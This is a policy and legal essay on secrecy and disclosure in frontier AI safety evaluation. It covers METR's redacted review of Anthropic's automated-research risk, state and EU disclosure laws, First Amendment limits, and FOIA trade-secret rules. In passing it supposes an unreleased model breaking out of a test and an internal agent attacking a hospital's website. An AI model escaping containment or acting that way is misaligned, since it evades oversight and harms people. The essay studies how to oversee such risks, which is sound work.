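1. Models improve because developers use more computing power and because they find better algorithms. If progress doubled and computing power grew no faster than before, algorithms must have improved at more than twice their old rate.
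2. The exact figure depends on how much algorithms contributed before. If they accounted for half of the earlier progress, their rate must have tripled. If they accounted for two-thirds, it must have risen two and a half times. Cotra used a range of two to three times.
3. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. Cotra assumed that the two matter equally in finding better algorithms. Under that assumption, the speed-up in labour is the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times.
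4. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she raised her estimate to perhaps ten times.

The second step needs an estimate of algorithmic progress, which is on the list of evidence METR could not describe. Cotra had to assume a number, though her colleagues may have seen the actual figure. Her result is close to the employees' estimate of twelve, but both are rough guesses.

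Readers who can't check the evidence themselves have more reason to care about reviewers' conflicts of interest. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies.

Anthropic also influenced what METR could investigate. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there was no finding to redact. Readers know about the check only because METR mentioned it.

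### Two versions of an estimate

METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

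METR used figures in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 times from one leading indicator, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was true of the central estimate, but a reader would not have guessed how close that estimate was to two, or that the company thought the speed-up might already have exceeded two.

The difference mattered because the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is a doubling of the pace of progress. According to Cotra, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the acceleration must plausibly come from AI automating the research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that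 they had already crossed this early-warning threshold.

Anthropic had reasons to think its estimate was too high, and a public summary can't include every doubt. But the doubt it left out took one sentence, which could not have helped a rival train a better model. Anthropic was allowed to redact non-public information from METR's work in November, yet the sentence and the figure of 1.97 are now public. It is hard to see how commercial value could have justified leaving the sentence out in August.

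METR's correction appeared twelve weeks after the risk report and sixteen weeks after the end of the period the report covered. By then, Anthropic had warned investors that it might soon meet the threshold. If AI is doubling the pace of research, a delay of a few months leaves outsiders further behind than it used to.

### The dispute over editorial control

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI backed "editorial independence" a few days later. On 13 October, however, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the negotiations who said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

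The companies feared that evaluators embedded at one developer would carry its secrets to another. One proposal was to bar evaluators from working at a rival at the same time. Another was to have the company's employees watch the evaluators work. That might prevent leaks, but an engineer might be less willing to criticise a safety test to evaluators with a manager in the room.

Another person told Reuters that the information developers most want to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. These sources were anonymous and the talks were still changing, so the story is weak evidence about the final terms. METR's published terms are better evidence, and they confirm that Anthropic kept a broad right to redact.

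Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) that it was giving METR access similar to an employee's because it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety. Some of the information could help malicious people, and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this information and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public.

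Three weeks later, METR published its conclusions without most of its best evidence. Anthropic had kept Amodei's promise in its narrowest sense, because METR retained control of its methods and conclusions. But when an evaluator cannot publish its evidence, readers have to take its conclusions on trust, even if they are correct.

### Public conclusions and secret facts

METR's report was almost the reverse of what a freedom-of-information request would produce. An agency that claims the deliberative process privilege must usually release the facts and may withhold the opinions. METR's readers got many of the opinions and too few of the facts:

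| Information | Fact or judgment | Under a rule that protects candour | METR's public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress has roughly doubled | Judgment | Could stay private | Published |
| AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration | Judgment | Could stay private | Published |
| Staff feel about twelve times faster | Judgment | Could stay private | Published |
| Growth in the capability index | Mostly fact | Public | Published |
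| Key intermediate measures | Probably mostly fact | Public | Redacted |
| Estimates of algorithmic progress | Mixed | Open to dispute | Redacted |
| Forecasts for future models | Judgment | Could stay private | Redacted |

The reversal is incomplete, since Anthropic let METR publish some measurements and withheld some forecasts. Anthropic said it was concerned about what other developers could learn, and it doesn't seem to have based its redactions on whether something was a fact or an opinion. A rival might copy a training method after seeing how well it worked, but it can't use an employee's feeling that she works faster.

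A law that protected only staff deliberations would therefore not have settled this dispute, because Anthropic was not defending its redaction of the measurements as a way to protect candid discussion. Lawmakers who want the evidence would have to decide how far its commercial value justifies withholding it, and from whom.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason deserves some weight even from people who don't care about Anthropic's profits, because publishing the details could harm everyone if rapid AI progress is itself dangerous. The danger in this case is a faster race between developers, rather than a criminal using the information to build a weapon.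 But publishing the details could also reduce Anthropic's lead, so outsiders can't easily tell whether safety or commercial concerns mattered more.

The best argument for publishing the evidence is that nobody yet knows how to measure the risk. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written before METR's assessment came out, argues that outsiders should have to trust evaluators to be honest, but not to get every difficult scientific judgment right. Publishing the evidence would let independent scientists reach their own conclusions and would expose evaluators who were careless or too friendly to a company. It would also help developers learn from each other's safety work, because social and legal obstacles make it hard for competitors to share details privately.

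That last benefit is very close to the harm that Anthropic fears. The same internal document could describe a better way to monitor AI agents, which is worth spreading, and a better way to train them, which may not be. Cotra accepted that evaluators would have to redact some material to protect intellectual property. METR itself had not published the prompts or code it used to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

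Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was more forgiving. He praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and wished it had redacted less, but would accept the redactions if there would otherwise have been no report. That is reasonable for a voluntary arrangement, since Anthropic could have refused METR entry, but it would be a poor guide for a law, because a regulator with the power to demand evidence would not have to bargain for it.

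### Parliament asks for the missing evidence

Liam Byrne chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade. On 27 November he asked Anthropic for the complete METR report by 4 December, or else an explanation of each redaction, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*.

Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. Pip White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, wrote in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. White's only stated reason for all the redactions was that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue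 to assess".

A single reason given for all redactions is difficult to assess because it may justify withholding a measure of how well a training method works but not a general description of a bottleneck. A separate explanation for each redaction, which courts often require from agencies, would have let the committee challenge the weaker claims without seeing the redacted text.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day and narrowed his request to a confidential copy of the report by 11 December. He recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that it did not prevent Anthropic from showing the report to the committee in confidence. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that developers were putting competition ahead of public safety. As of 5 December, the deadline had not yet passed.

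Anthropic's stated reason is a weaker ground for refusing Byrne's second request, because a parliamentary committee does not train AI models. Anthropic had also already shown the evidence to METR, so it evidently trusted some outsiders to keep it confidential. But politicians may be less likely to keep secrets than evaluators under contract. In 2018 another Commons committee obtained and published internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed. Anthropic could reasonably ask who would read the report, where the committee would keep it, and whether members could later vote to publish it.

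The committee might also need help interpreting what it received. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's remained very uncertain. A member of Parliament with the full report could see how much of the conclusion rested on measurements and how much on METR's judgment, but would probably want METR's staff there to explain the evidence.

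The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz endorsed the idea. Anthropic would then face a legal demand rather than a request, and would have to persuade someone outside the company that the evidence should stay secret.

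## What frontier AI laws require, and whether a state can compel a company's opinions

Anthropic's agreement with METR let the company redact any non-public information. Developers have less freedom to redact the safety documents that California's SB 53 requires them to publish, because the law lists the permitted grounds for redaction and requires developers to explain what they have removed.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million.

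### Plans, results and confidential summaries

A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. AGORA's text of the law lists ten subjects for the framework, including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it reviews risk assessments before deciding to release a model. The developer must also carry out these plans, so the state can check them against what happened. For example, if a company writes that five experts will review any score above 60%, an official can ask whether they did.

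The developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. The law does not require a developer to publish its reasons for releasing a model.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information counts as the report.

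The law does not specify any tests or define a "result". The invented biological test produced scores of 36%, 62% and 8% and split the experts three to two. The company could arguably comply by writing that it had tested the model for biological risk and concluded that it had not crossed the threshold. Readers would get the majority's judgment but none of the scores, much as METR's readers got its conclusions without most of the measurements.

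Large developers also assess the risk from models they use internally. They send California's emergency services office a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Legislators removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements shortly before passing it. The office must limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the state's public-records law does not apply to them. Since the developer writes the summary, even the office may see a conclusion without the evidence for it.

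### Misleading statements and permitted redactions

SB 53's ban on misleading statements partly makes up for the missing definition of a result. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. The invented company might break this rule if it published the 8% score without mentioning that the safeguards were on and that nobody had tried to defeat them. The ban could also apply to a blog post or an interview, because it is not limited to the required reports.

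But the ban exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Because three of the five experts agreed, the company could probably defend a claim that the risk was low. The state attorney general, who enforces the law, might respond by citing the memo advising a delay and the record of the two dissents. Internal debate can therefore become evidence, as it does in securities cases, and SB 53 creates no privilege that would let the company withhold it.

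A developer may redact the documents the law requires it to publish where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character of what it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without exposing the protected information. It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

These grounds for redaction cover danger and trade secrets, but not candour or embarrassment. If the company's draft report mentioned the two dissenting experts, the company could not black out that sentence just to keep experts frank in future. It could easily leave the sentence out of the final version, though, because the law requires only summaries that staff write for publication. SB 53 protects candour by not requiring companies to disclose the memos, drafts and minutes behind those summaries.

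The same feature weakens the redaction clause. A company that omits the 62% score from its summary has not redacted anything, so it doesn't have to tell readers that a score is missing or explain why. A stronger clause would require a developer to list the evaluations behind each summary and explain why it left out any result.

SB 53's redaction clause covers only published documents. Martinez, writing for the *American University Business Law Review*, infers that a developer cannot redact what it sends to the state alone. That would help the regulator but create a problem for a developer whose assessment contains another company's secrets, such as details of licensed data. Confidentiality agreements often allow disclosures that the law compels, but Martinez warns that this exception may not cover disclosures that SB 53 merely permits.

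### New York, Illinois and the European Union

When Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, he described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027.

According to *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026), New York's RAISE Act imposes requirements like California's. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks, and The Paypers reports that fines for a first violation reach $1 million.

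Illinois's SB 315 goes further and is, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. California's legislators dropped an audit requirement from their bill. An earlier version, which appears in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required annual audits from 2030. The auditor would have judged whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol, noted any substantial failures, and sent the attorney general a high-level summary.

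An auditor who can read private records could notice that a company had left its worst score out of a summary, without anyone having to publish the staff's memos. But an auditor who checks only whether the company followed its own protocol may never assess whether the protocol was good. If the protocol allowed weak elicitation, the company could pass the audit with a misleadingly low score.

The European Union relies more heavily on its regulator. A developer that signs the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of its riskiest models, normally by the time it puts the model on the market. The report includes test results and random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. In it, the developer also explains in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, what foreseeable conditions would undermine that explanation, and how it decided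 to go ahead. The developer may redact the office's copy only where national security law requires it. The public gets a summary at most, and the developer can remove sensitive commercial information from it.

Unlike California's law, the code requires companies to give their reasons for releasing a model, though mostly to the regulator rather than the public. Even the AI Office receives only the finished justification, which may include little of what staff argued beforehand.

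| Law | Facts required | Judgments required | Who sees them |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Product details; summarised results of risk assessments | How the developer sets thresholds; its assessments of catastrophic risk | The public, except that only the state sees summaries about internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | The public and the state |
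| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar, plus the records that auditors need from 2028 | Similar, plus the auditor's opinion | The public, the state and the auditor |
| EU code of practice | Test results, with sample inputs and outputs | Why the risks are acceptable; how the company decided | The AI Office; the public sees a summary at most |

California is still working out how to apply SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the approach behind the law. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies gain the power to check the companies' claims. The choices the study lists for California include which companies such rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort information about incidents.

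Checking appears to be less developed than disclosure. Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Two of them have since moved to organisations with a stake in these questions, one to the California office that receives the reports and the other to Anthropic.

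### When a state can make a company speak

If California tried to fix the gaps in SB 53 by demanding more detail, it could run into the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, describe three tests that American judges use:

| Test | When judges apply it | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
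| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone must say | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law; laws rarely survive |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review | Commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" | A reasonable connection to a substantial interest, without an undue burden; most laws survive |

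The lenient test is named after Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost. His advertisement did not mention that they might still owe court costs. In 1985 the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require lawyers to disclose those costs in such advertisements, because an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding facts about his own services.

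The Court narrowed the test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had ordered licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services, not the centres' own, and because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". It said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or requirements to disclose uncontroversial facts about commercial products, which helps states that want to regulate AI.

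Companies have since argued that disagreement among scientists also makes a disclosure controversial. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a local rule requiring shops to warn customers about radiation from phones carried in a pocket. But courts have since struck down cancer warnings for glyphosate, a weedkiller, and acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, because scientists disputed the danger.

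Experts dispute whether AI models could cause a catastrophe, so a state would struggle to defend a rule requiring developers to print a warning of catastrophe on their products. It could more easily require a developer to publish its own test results, because a score of 31 out of 50 is accurate whichever experts are right.

### Two rulings against compelled opinions

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The court held that these reports were not commercial speech and that the requirement would probably fail strict scrutiny. It accepted that a state might require companies to disclose their existing moderation policies, but objected that California had chosen politically charged categories and made companies state their position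 on each.

The judges also suggested narrower rules. Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, quotes one that would have a company disclose a sample of the posts it had removed without explaining why it removed them. That rule would separate facts from reasons, much as freedom-of-information law does. Goldman, a law professor, was unimpressed because the judges conceded that their alternatives might also be unconstitutional.

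Three weeks earlier, the same court had decided *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), which is closer to AI safety because it concerned risk assessments. California required businesses to write a report before offering an online service that children were likely to use. The report had to assess risks to children, such as exposure to harmful content, and the business had to plan how to reduce them. The judges objected that the state was making businesses "opine on" harm to children, and applied strict scrutiny. They contrasted this with another California rule that requires companies to disclose purely factual information, the number of privacy requests they receive.

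The ruling could affect laws well beyond those covering children's services. National Law Review's *Are Data Practice Risk Assessments at Risk in the US?* counts 18 state privacy laws that require assessments of high-risk uses of personal data. In a later appeal over the same California law, the Ninth Circuit noted that the state still could not enforce the report requirement.

A developer could rely on this case to argue that SB 53 also forces it to give opinions about risk. California could answer that the 2024 laws asked companies to judge other people's speech, which made judges worry about censorship, while testing whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen is more like testing whether a ladder will hold. This answer is incomplete because a language model's output is also text, and a developer has to decide which text is dangerous. But SB 53 reduces the problem by excluding information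 already available elsewhere in substantially similar form.

### Emissions, drug prices and training data

A ruling on 9 November 2026 drew a clearer line between facts and judgments. Business groups had challenged two California climate laws that required large companies to report, respectively, their greenhouse gas emissions and the financial risks they faced from climate change. In *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, Stempel (2026) called the result a partial victory for the businesses.

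The Ninth Circuit panel treated reporting of a company's own emissions, including those from the energy it buys, as commercial speech. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the majority reasoned that these figures "function like product warnings in capital markets", because high emissions may signal lower returns. The rule did not require companies to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policies. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny and concluded that the rule would probably pass, partly because studies had found that compulsory reporting cut emissions by about 7 to 8%.

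The majority reached the opposite conclusion about emissions from suppliers and customers. A company would have to collect those figures from others or estimate them from industry averages, and the majority thought the figures had too little to do with the company's own operations to count as commercial speech.

The Ninth Circuit majority held that the whole law on climate risks was probably unconstitutional. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies would have had to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputation, and judge how climate change should affect their plans. The majority considered these subjective judgments on a contested political subject.

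A divided panel made this preliminary decision, and other judges may still review it. The decision also shows the danger of putting facts and opinions in one statute. WilmerHale warns that if the trial court finds that the rule on suppliers' emissions can't be separated from the rest of the law, companies may no longer have to report their own emissions either. Lawmakers who want both test scores and risk opinions from AI developers should put them in separate provisions and state that each remains in force if a court strikes down the other.

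The ruling also shows that states need evidence for the benefits they claim. California argued that emissions reports would prevent companies from misleading consumers, but the judges found too little support for this in the record. A state defending an AI law might have to show that publishing safety scores helps buyers, investors or the public. Few developers have published such scores for long enough to provide much evidence.

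Another decision suggests that a state can demand some explanations along with facts. Oregon requires drug makers to report information about large price increases, including the factors that contributed to them. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit classified the required reports as commercial speech because they contained economic information about particular products on the market. It reversed a ruling for the industry on its First Amendment claim.

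The first test for AI is a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to block California's AB 2013. The law requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, covering twelve topics such as its sources, its size and whether it includes personal information. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law for the time being. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they would help people compare products.

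Bernal was inclined to see the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, but he declined to use the lenient *Zauderer* test. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that he noted the Supreme Court had used it only to correct misleading advertising. He applied intermediate scrutiny and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remained in force. If even a requirement to describe training data in general terms fails in court, developers will have a better argument against having to publish detailed test results.

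The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends speakers against the government, took California's side. In *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, it argues that states should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products. It also objects to letting companies decide what the public may know about the systems they build.

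### A score, a rating and a reason

Suppose a state demanded that the invented company publish its test scores, a rating of the model's risk, and its reasons for releasing the model.

A requirement to disclose the scores would be the easiest to defend, because they describe the company's own product, the company already has them, and a hospital or school might use them to choose a model. A judge who thought the subject too controversial for *Zauderer* might still uphold the requirement under intermediate scrutiny, as the climate panel did with emissions. Also requiring the test conditions would make the scores more accurate without asking the company for an opinion.

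The case would be harder to make for a model that the company uses only internally, because nobody is buying it. The climate ruling suggests a possible answer, since it tied emissions to investors' decisions rather than customers' purchases. An investor might care that an unreleased model had broken out of a test, but this argument would be weak for a small risk to the public that costs the company nothing.

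The risk rating is more vulnerable to legal challenge. To call the model's risk "low", the experts have to predict how many people would misuse it and how well other defences would work. Those predictions resemble the forecasts in the climate-risk law. If the state also defined "low", the company could object that it had to speak in the government's terms.

California could reply that safety ratings are commercial speech. Developers publish them in the documents that accompany product launches, and Anthropic, for example, already rates the risk from misaligned models. A rating of a company's own product is also less political than an opinion about climate policy. SB 53 strengthens this argument by letting each developer set its own thresholds and report under its own framework, which makes the report resemble the existing policies that the *X Corp.* judges thought a state could require. But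 a developer could object that its framework exists only because California ordered it to write one covering ten subjects.

This objection has some force, so a careful law would ask the developer which level on its own scale it assigned to the model. Although the level expresses a judgment, the assignment is a historical fact. Requiring the developer to make a new assessment of how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe would be closer to the reports that the Ninth Circuit blocked.

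A requirement to state the reasons for a release is easier to defend. Sokhansanj and Arnold mention that a court applied *Zauderer* to an SEC rule requiring companies to state why they were buying back their own shares, though the SEC later lost the rule for unrelated reasons. Oregon's drug law also requires explanations of past business decisions. If the company says it released the model because it scored 8% with safeguards on, that is a factual claim about a past decision, and the company's records can show whether it is true.

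A law could lose this advantage if it required developers to justify the risk to society, which takes a moral argument, rather than report which findings they relied on. The *X Corp.* judges also preferred a sample of removed posts to an explanation of each removal, so a developer could argue that its reasons deserve protection too. The state could reply that choosing to sell a product is a commercial decision, unlike the editorial decision of which posts to carry.

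Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts tied to a product or service instead of judgments, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. A law written this way would leave out most deliberative material, but the reason would be to respect free speech rather than to keep advice frank. Ninth Circuit rulings don't bind the federal courts that would hear challenges to New York's or Illinois's law, and some courts apply *Zauderer* more broadly.

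### Reports that only a regulator reads

A state could try to avoid the problem by collecting companies' opinions in confidence, as the European code does. California argued along these lines in the *NetChoice* case, where businesses would have given their reports to the attorney general instead of publishing them. In a passage that Techdirt quotes, the judges rejected the argument that confidentiality took the reports outside the First Amendment.

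Confidentiality should still strengthen the legal case for a disclosure requirement. A company that gives a regulator its risk estimate confidentially does not have to criticise its own product in front of customers, and readers will not mistake the government's categories for the company's beliefs. Under tests of whether a law goes further than necessary, a confidential report is a smaller burden than a public one. This argument would help defend SB 53's quarterly summaries and a new duty to send the state the reasons for each release.

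A regulator may have a stronger constitutional case if it asks for an existing document. The businesses in *NetChoice* had to write opinions that they might never have formed otherwise, whereas a developer's staff have usually written their risk assessment before a regulator asks to see it. American agencies routinely demand internal records when they investigate companies. A state might therefore find it easier to obtain the biologist's memo in an investigation than to make her employer publish a new opinion about the same risk, so the First Amendment can't be relied on to protect candour inside a company.

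Collecting information confidentially also depends on the state's ability to keep it secret. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to give the attorney general the names of their major donors. The state had promised to keep the names private, but the charities' lawyers found nearly 2,000 confidential donor forms on the state's public website.

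## Safety records held by governments: trade secrets and the checking of redactions

An agency that receives a developer's safety findings decides who else can read them, and it may publish none of them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI-testing body, has published evaluations of Chinese models and reported security weaknesses in DeepSeek's. In June, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings. Two months later, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cited reporting that the centre had also removed documentation about its testing agreements with companies.

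Once a federal agency holds a developer's safety records, outsiders can request them under the Freedom of Information Act. The exemption for government deliberations rarely fits a company's own documents, so an agency that wants to withhold them is more likely to rely on Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from someone outside the government.

### How Exemption 4 came to cover safety reports

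After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American nuclear operators set up an institute to study incidents and warn one another about them. Its reports drew on frank comments from plant staff. The institute voluntarily gave copies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, on condition that the commission would not release them without the institute's consent. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, asked the commission for the reports.

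Under a test from 1974, an agency could withhold such information only if disclosure would probably make similar information harder to get in future or cause the company substantial competitive harm. In *Critical Mass v. NRC* (1992), the D.C. Circuit kept that test for information that companies had to provide. For information they gave voluntarily, it required only that the company would customarily keep the information from the public. The operators' safety reports met this easier test and stayed secret.

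The institute mainly worried that plant staff would stop speaking frankly, so Exemption 4, which covers business information, ended up protecting candour. But it does not separate facts from advice, and could cover an account of a failed valve as fully as an engineer's opinion about who should have replaced it.

Critical Mass objected that agencies and companies could now keep information secret by agreeing to treat it as voluntary, even if the agency had the power to demand it. The judges replied that the Act does not require agencies to use their powers in the way that makes the most information public. The objection matters for AI because much of the federal government's testing of models is voluntary.

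The Supreme Court went further in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much each shop in the country received from food stamps. The trial judge applied the 1974 test and ordered disclosure after finding that it would not cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court reversed because that test had no basis in the statute's text. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Justice Breyer, writing for three justices, would also have required some genuine harm to the owner's business, because he feared that the government and a company could otherwise hide their dealings whenever both wanted to.

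Suppose the developer in the invented biological test gives federal testers its score of 62% with the safeguards off. The developer has never published the score, and the testers promise to keep it confidential. The score is a fact, not advice, but under *Argus Leader* the agency has a strong argument for withholding it. Federal policy already includes such promises. The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* quotes a June 2026 order under which developers give the government early access to models, subject to "nondisclosure requirements".

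The 2016 amendment that requires agencies to foresee harm from disclosure before withholding a record also limits Exemption 4, and many trial judges have read it as restoring some need to show commercial harm. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit also held that information is not commercial merely because releasing it would hurt a business, so a developer could not rely on embarrassment alone to keep a record secret.

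Officials still have reasons to side with the company. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority, and a company can sue to stop a release. An official who wrongly withholds a score will usually face only a court order to release it. FOIA also provides for disciplinary proceedings against staff who withhold records arbitrarily, and for contempt if an agency disobeys the order.

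### Secret details of car crashes

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, requires carmakers to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. In March, Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) invoked Exemption 4 for marked information about eight reported incidents. In a related lawsuit, the *Washington Post* sought safety records that Tesla had given the regulator. According to The Drive's *Elon Musk's Tesla Cries Competitive Harm Over Self-Driving Crash Data Disclosure*, Tesla argued that competitors would normally have to spend a lot of money to find out what they could learn from the data.

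The judge accepted much of this argument. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reports that the crash descriptions and the hardware and software versions counted as confidential because releasing them would cause competitive harm. But the regulator had not shown that releasing data on the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed to work, would cause such harm.

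All three categories have equivalents in AI. The crash description resembles an incident report, the software version resembles the model version, and the design conditions resemble the intended uses in a system card. Without the version, readers can't tell whether the company had already fixed the fault. The ruling is evidence that the foreseeable-harm requirement has some effect, since the regulator failed to justify withholding one of the categories.

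Exemption 4 can also protect the method behind a public claim. Tyson Foods sent the US agriculture department documents to support a climate-friendly label for beef. According to LAW.co's *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2026), a judge let the department withhold parts of an accounting methodology and a production plan because disclosure would foreseeably cause competitive harm. Shoppers therefore can't fully check how the company justified the label. Parts of the justification for a developer's claim that its model is low-risk could be withheld in the same way.

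### Laws that put safety facts above business secrecy

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main US chemicals law, companies can generally keep commercial information that they file with the Environmental Protection Agency confidential. But this protection does not cover health and safety studies of a chemical that has gone on sale, or of one that the law requires a company to test or to notify the agency about. The definition of a study is broad and includes the underlying data. If a solvent on sale causes tumours in rats, for example, its maker can't withhold that finding on the grounds that it would be useful to competitors.

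The exception does not let the agency reveal how a company makes a chemical or the proportions of the ingredients in a mixture. Since 2016, companies have had to justify most other secrecy claims when they make them, and these claims expire after ten years unless the company justifies them again.

Under a similar rule in European Union law, EU bodies must presume that the public interest in information about emissions into the environment outweighs a company's commercial interests. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that emissions include pesticides that farmers spray, as long as the release is real or foreseeable. It also held that the rule covers the information people need to check whether an official assessment of the emissions is correct.

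In 2019, the EU's General Court annulled the EU food safety authority's refusal to release parts of unpublished studies on whether the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer. Members of the European Parliament had requested the studies. The authority had released raw data and findings but withheld the sections on methods and experimental conditions and on results and discussion. The court held that a company's commercial interests could not justify withholding the methods or the scientists' discussion of their results, so this rule discloses more scientific opinion than one that releases only facts.

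### A similar rule for AI evaluations

A rule for AI modelled on these laws would override business secrecy for the results of safety evaluations and for what readers need to interpret them: the model version, the safeguard settings, the elicitation method, the number of attempts, the grading method and any tests the developer abandoned. It should cover models used only inside the company as well as those on sale, because an internal agent can also break into a hospital's website. The chemicals law similarly covers some substances before they reach the market.

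The rule should leave out the equivalent of a manufacturing process, such as a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its training methods and the recipe for its training data. It should also leave out staff advice, which is neither a test result nor a test condition. A technical report on what a test measured would be harder to exclude. European judges would probably treat it like the glyphosate scientists' discussion, whereas some American judges would treat it as opinion.

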